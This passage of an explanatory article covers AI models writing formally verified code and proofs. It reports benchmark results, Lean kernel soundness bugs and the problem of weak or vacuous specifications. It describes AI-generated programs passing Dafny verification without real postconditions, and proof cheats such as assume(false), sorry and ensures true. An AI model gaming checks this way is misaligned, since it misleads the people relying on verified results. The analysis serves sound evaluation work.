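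Small kernels can also have bugs. In July, Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Six days later, the developers fixed a second bug, which also affected the procedure they recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. According to their account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, this bug came to light after someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers, that relied on it. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus proof as correct in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug that allowed this affected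 all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

One protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, which makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. The kernel nanoda, written in Rust, did not have the second July bug, but it had a different one, and Ramana Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both.

### From one solution in 161 to 59

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating code and a proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and gave nine models five attempts at most tasks, returning the verifier's error messages after each failure:

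| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The success rates leave out tasks that failed quality checks and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. The mix of tasks also differed between languages, but the languages ranked in the same order on versions of the HumanEval problems. At least one model solved 93 percent of these in Dafny, 26 percent in Verus and 8 percent in Lean.

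Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons. Rust limits the size of its whole numbers and Dafny doesn't, so a Verus proof of `deposit` must also show that the new balance isn't too large to store. Models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof after every step, while the models saw it only five times.

The Lean versions of HumanEval came from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 problems designed to test the whole process. The model reads an English description and writes a formal specification. It must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best methods completed one of the 161 problems.

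Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with coding agents that could query Lean's language server and search its mathematical library:

| Agent and model | Programs proved against the reference | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 105 of 161 | 56 of 161 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 104 of 161 | 55 of 161 |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 77 of 161 | 35 of 161 |

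An extra run that let Claude propose several specifications per problem raised its total to 59. In Bursuc and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-5 proved 3.7 percent of programs against the same references, whereas GPT-5.4 proved 65 percent here. Part of that gain comes from the agents' tools and longer working time.

Most attempts at harder problems still fail. In VeriContest, the task is to write verified Rust programs from English descriptions, and 687 of the problems come from the practice site LeetCode. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that on these problems GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.9 percent of the time. The paper's system, VCG, divides the work among seven agents running Opus 4.7 and reached 7.8 percent with more attempts and repairs.

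Most of these tasks involve a single short function. *P³* (2026) introduces an exception, Lean4Commit0, which takes its tasks from real libraries on GitHub. None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Thirteen million lines of Lean

Mathematics gives better evidence of the length of checked proof a model can now produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, has 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September, Anthropic announced that its system had taken 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

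Four days later OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise it in Lean, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. About 45 percent of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of the three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's kernel catches this kind of error when it occurs in a step that the proof needs.

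Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Xena counts about 38 cases out of 290 where the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. In Xena's example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It cannot be proved, and anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof compiles and the mistake can go unnoticed.

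These results show that models can now write long proofs. The results are less informative about specifications, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is fixed and many mathematicians know it, while only the bank can decide what its withdrawals should do.

### Proving the wrong thing

If the only postcondition of `withdraw` were `balance >= 0`, Dafny would accept the body `balance := 0`. The proof would be valid even though every withdrawal would empty the account and lose the customer's money.

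Weak specifications can look impressive. In a presentation, Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the original fits within a size limit. This guarantee is useful, but a compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The converted library also passed a test suite, which provides evidence beyond what the theorem can offer.

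A proof can also pass because it assumes what it should show. The crudest way to do this in Verus is to write `assume(false)`. Anything follows from a false statement, so the verifier accepts whatever comes next. Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues' software searched for these tricks and also stopped models from replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. A contradictory precondition has a similar effect. If `withdraw` required `x` to be both positive and negative, any body would verify, because no caller could meet the precondition.

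Vempaty and colleagues found a less obvious case. They had Opus 4.7 write programs with a published method that uses Dafny as an intermediate step, and counted how many of the accepted programs had a postcondition at all:

| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Postcondition uses a definition from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
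| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The method's example prompt contained a function without a postcondition, followed by `expect` statements such as `expect acct.balance == 40;`. Dafny checks an `expect` when the program runs, but the verifier assumes it is true. Dafny had proved that most of these programs finish and avoid certain errors, but not that they give the right answer.

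The test in the last column is too strict. The specification of `withdraw` above would fail it because that specification states the rule directly instead of using a named definition. The column for programs with any postcondition is better evidence, and it already shows that "99.1 percent verified" is a misleading summary.

In VCG, every finished component has a postcondition tied to its specification, but Opus 4.7 writes the specification as well as the program and the proof. Of the verified programs, 11.5 percent failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8 percent failed them on the problems from VeriContest. Translation or the tests themselves may have caused some of these failures, but misread tasks probably caused many. If a model wrongly assumes that every withdrawal carries a fee, it can write the fee into both the specification and the code, which will then match despite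 the error.

People also write faulty specifications. Thakur and colleagues designed the CLEVER benchmark to exclude specifications that allow empty solutions, but Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 48 cases, the writer had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The other 32 were errors of meaning, including 21 in which the writer had misread the description.

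The most common Lean error, in 15 problems, was an "and" where the specification needed an "if". For the bank, the two versions would be:

- For every amount x, x is at most the balance **and** the balance falls by x.
- For every amount x, **if** x is at most the balance, the balance falls by x.

No program can satisfy the first, because some amounts are larger than the balance. A correct program would fail, and someone would probably investigate. But the agents also proved programs correct against many of the flawed references (34 for Claude, 33 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Kimi). They did so more often when the error weakened the reference. Trying to write and prove a program exposed only about half of the flawed references.

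Models can write better specifications than these failures suggest. By the agents' own assessment, Claude's specifications were valid readings of the description for 158 of the 161 problems in two runs, and Sosso and colleagues found its arguments reliable when they inspected them. This result may not carry over to a company's rules, which are often longer and less familiar than HumanEval problems.

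### Testing and reviewing a specification

A team can test a specification before proving anything about it. VeriContest's Post2Exe check turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect results. For a withdrawal of 10 from 50, the postconditions of `withdraw` should accept a new balance of 40 and reject 0, 39 and 50. The postcondition `balance >= 0` accepts all four, so the test shows that it is too weak.

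Such tests catch only the errors that their examples reveal. Sosso and colleagues found 80 defective specifications in CLEVER by comparing specifications, while an earlier study they cite tested CLEVER's specifications automatically and flagged 18. Testing a specification is still easier than testing the code, because one can write wrong answers by hand without a program that produces them.

Reviewers can also read the specification instead of the code. The papers for the ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August filled 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader could judge what had been proved from twelve formal statements. The bank's specification is four short lines, however long the code becomes.

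A short statement may depend on long definitions. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are part of the theorem, were right. Business software can have the same problem if `withdraw` refers to `availableBalance`, which depends on holds, fees and exchange rates. The 80 faulty references in CLEVER also show that short statements written by people can be wrong.

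Having one person or model write the specification and another write the code, without seeing each other's work, helps with errors that a single author would repeat. A stronger version has two authors write specifications separately, then uses a prover to check whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Sosso and colleagues found 13 CLEVER problems whose descriptions allowed more than one sensible reading, most often about unusual inputs. For example, someone at the bank would have to decide whether withdrawing zero is allowed.

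Independent models agree often but not always. GPT-5.4 attributed the fault to the reference in 76 of the 81 problems that the audit had marked as faulty, and Kimi did so in 62. Specifications can also agree and still be wrong. A few of Claude's specifications matched a flawed reference because they contained the same mistake, and two pairs counted as equivalent only because no program could satisfy either specification. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring at least one working program for each specification, which would rule out specifications that no program can satisfy.

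### Outside the proof

The Dafny proof of `withdraw` relies on assumptions about the code's surroundings, including that nothing else changes the balance while the method runs. If two of the bank's servers each read a balance of 50 and approve a withdrawal of 50 at the same moment, the customer gets 100. To rule this out, the specification must also describe the database and its locks.

Verified code can also fail because of a bug in the software that runs it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib on many unusual inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its memory, in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs Lean programs. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) objected to the title because the kernel, which checks proofs, did not cause the error. That distinction makes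 little difference to an attacker who can send files to the program.

Ordinary specifications don't limit how long a program may run. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. After translation into Python, only six passed the contest's tests, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The translation may have made some programs slower, but a verifier will also accept a program that tries every possibility even when a faster method exists.

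A program can leak secrets through its running time, a kind of side channel. Suppose a program compares the PIN a customer enters with the stored PIN, digit by digit, and stops at the first difference. It returns the right answer for every input, so it meets its specification. But a guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the PIN one digit at a time. A proof can rule out this leak only if the specification covers timing and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

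Bursuc and colleagues' tasks usually needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and success fell as the solutions grew longer. Checking a proof can also take a lot of memory. When Xena tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Software also changes more often than theorems do. If the bank decides to allow overdrafts, `balance >= 0` is no longer always true, and every proof that relied on it needs repair. A model may be able to rewrite the proofs overnight, but someone at the bank still has to read the new specification and decide whether it should allow an overdraft of 500 on a child's account.
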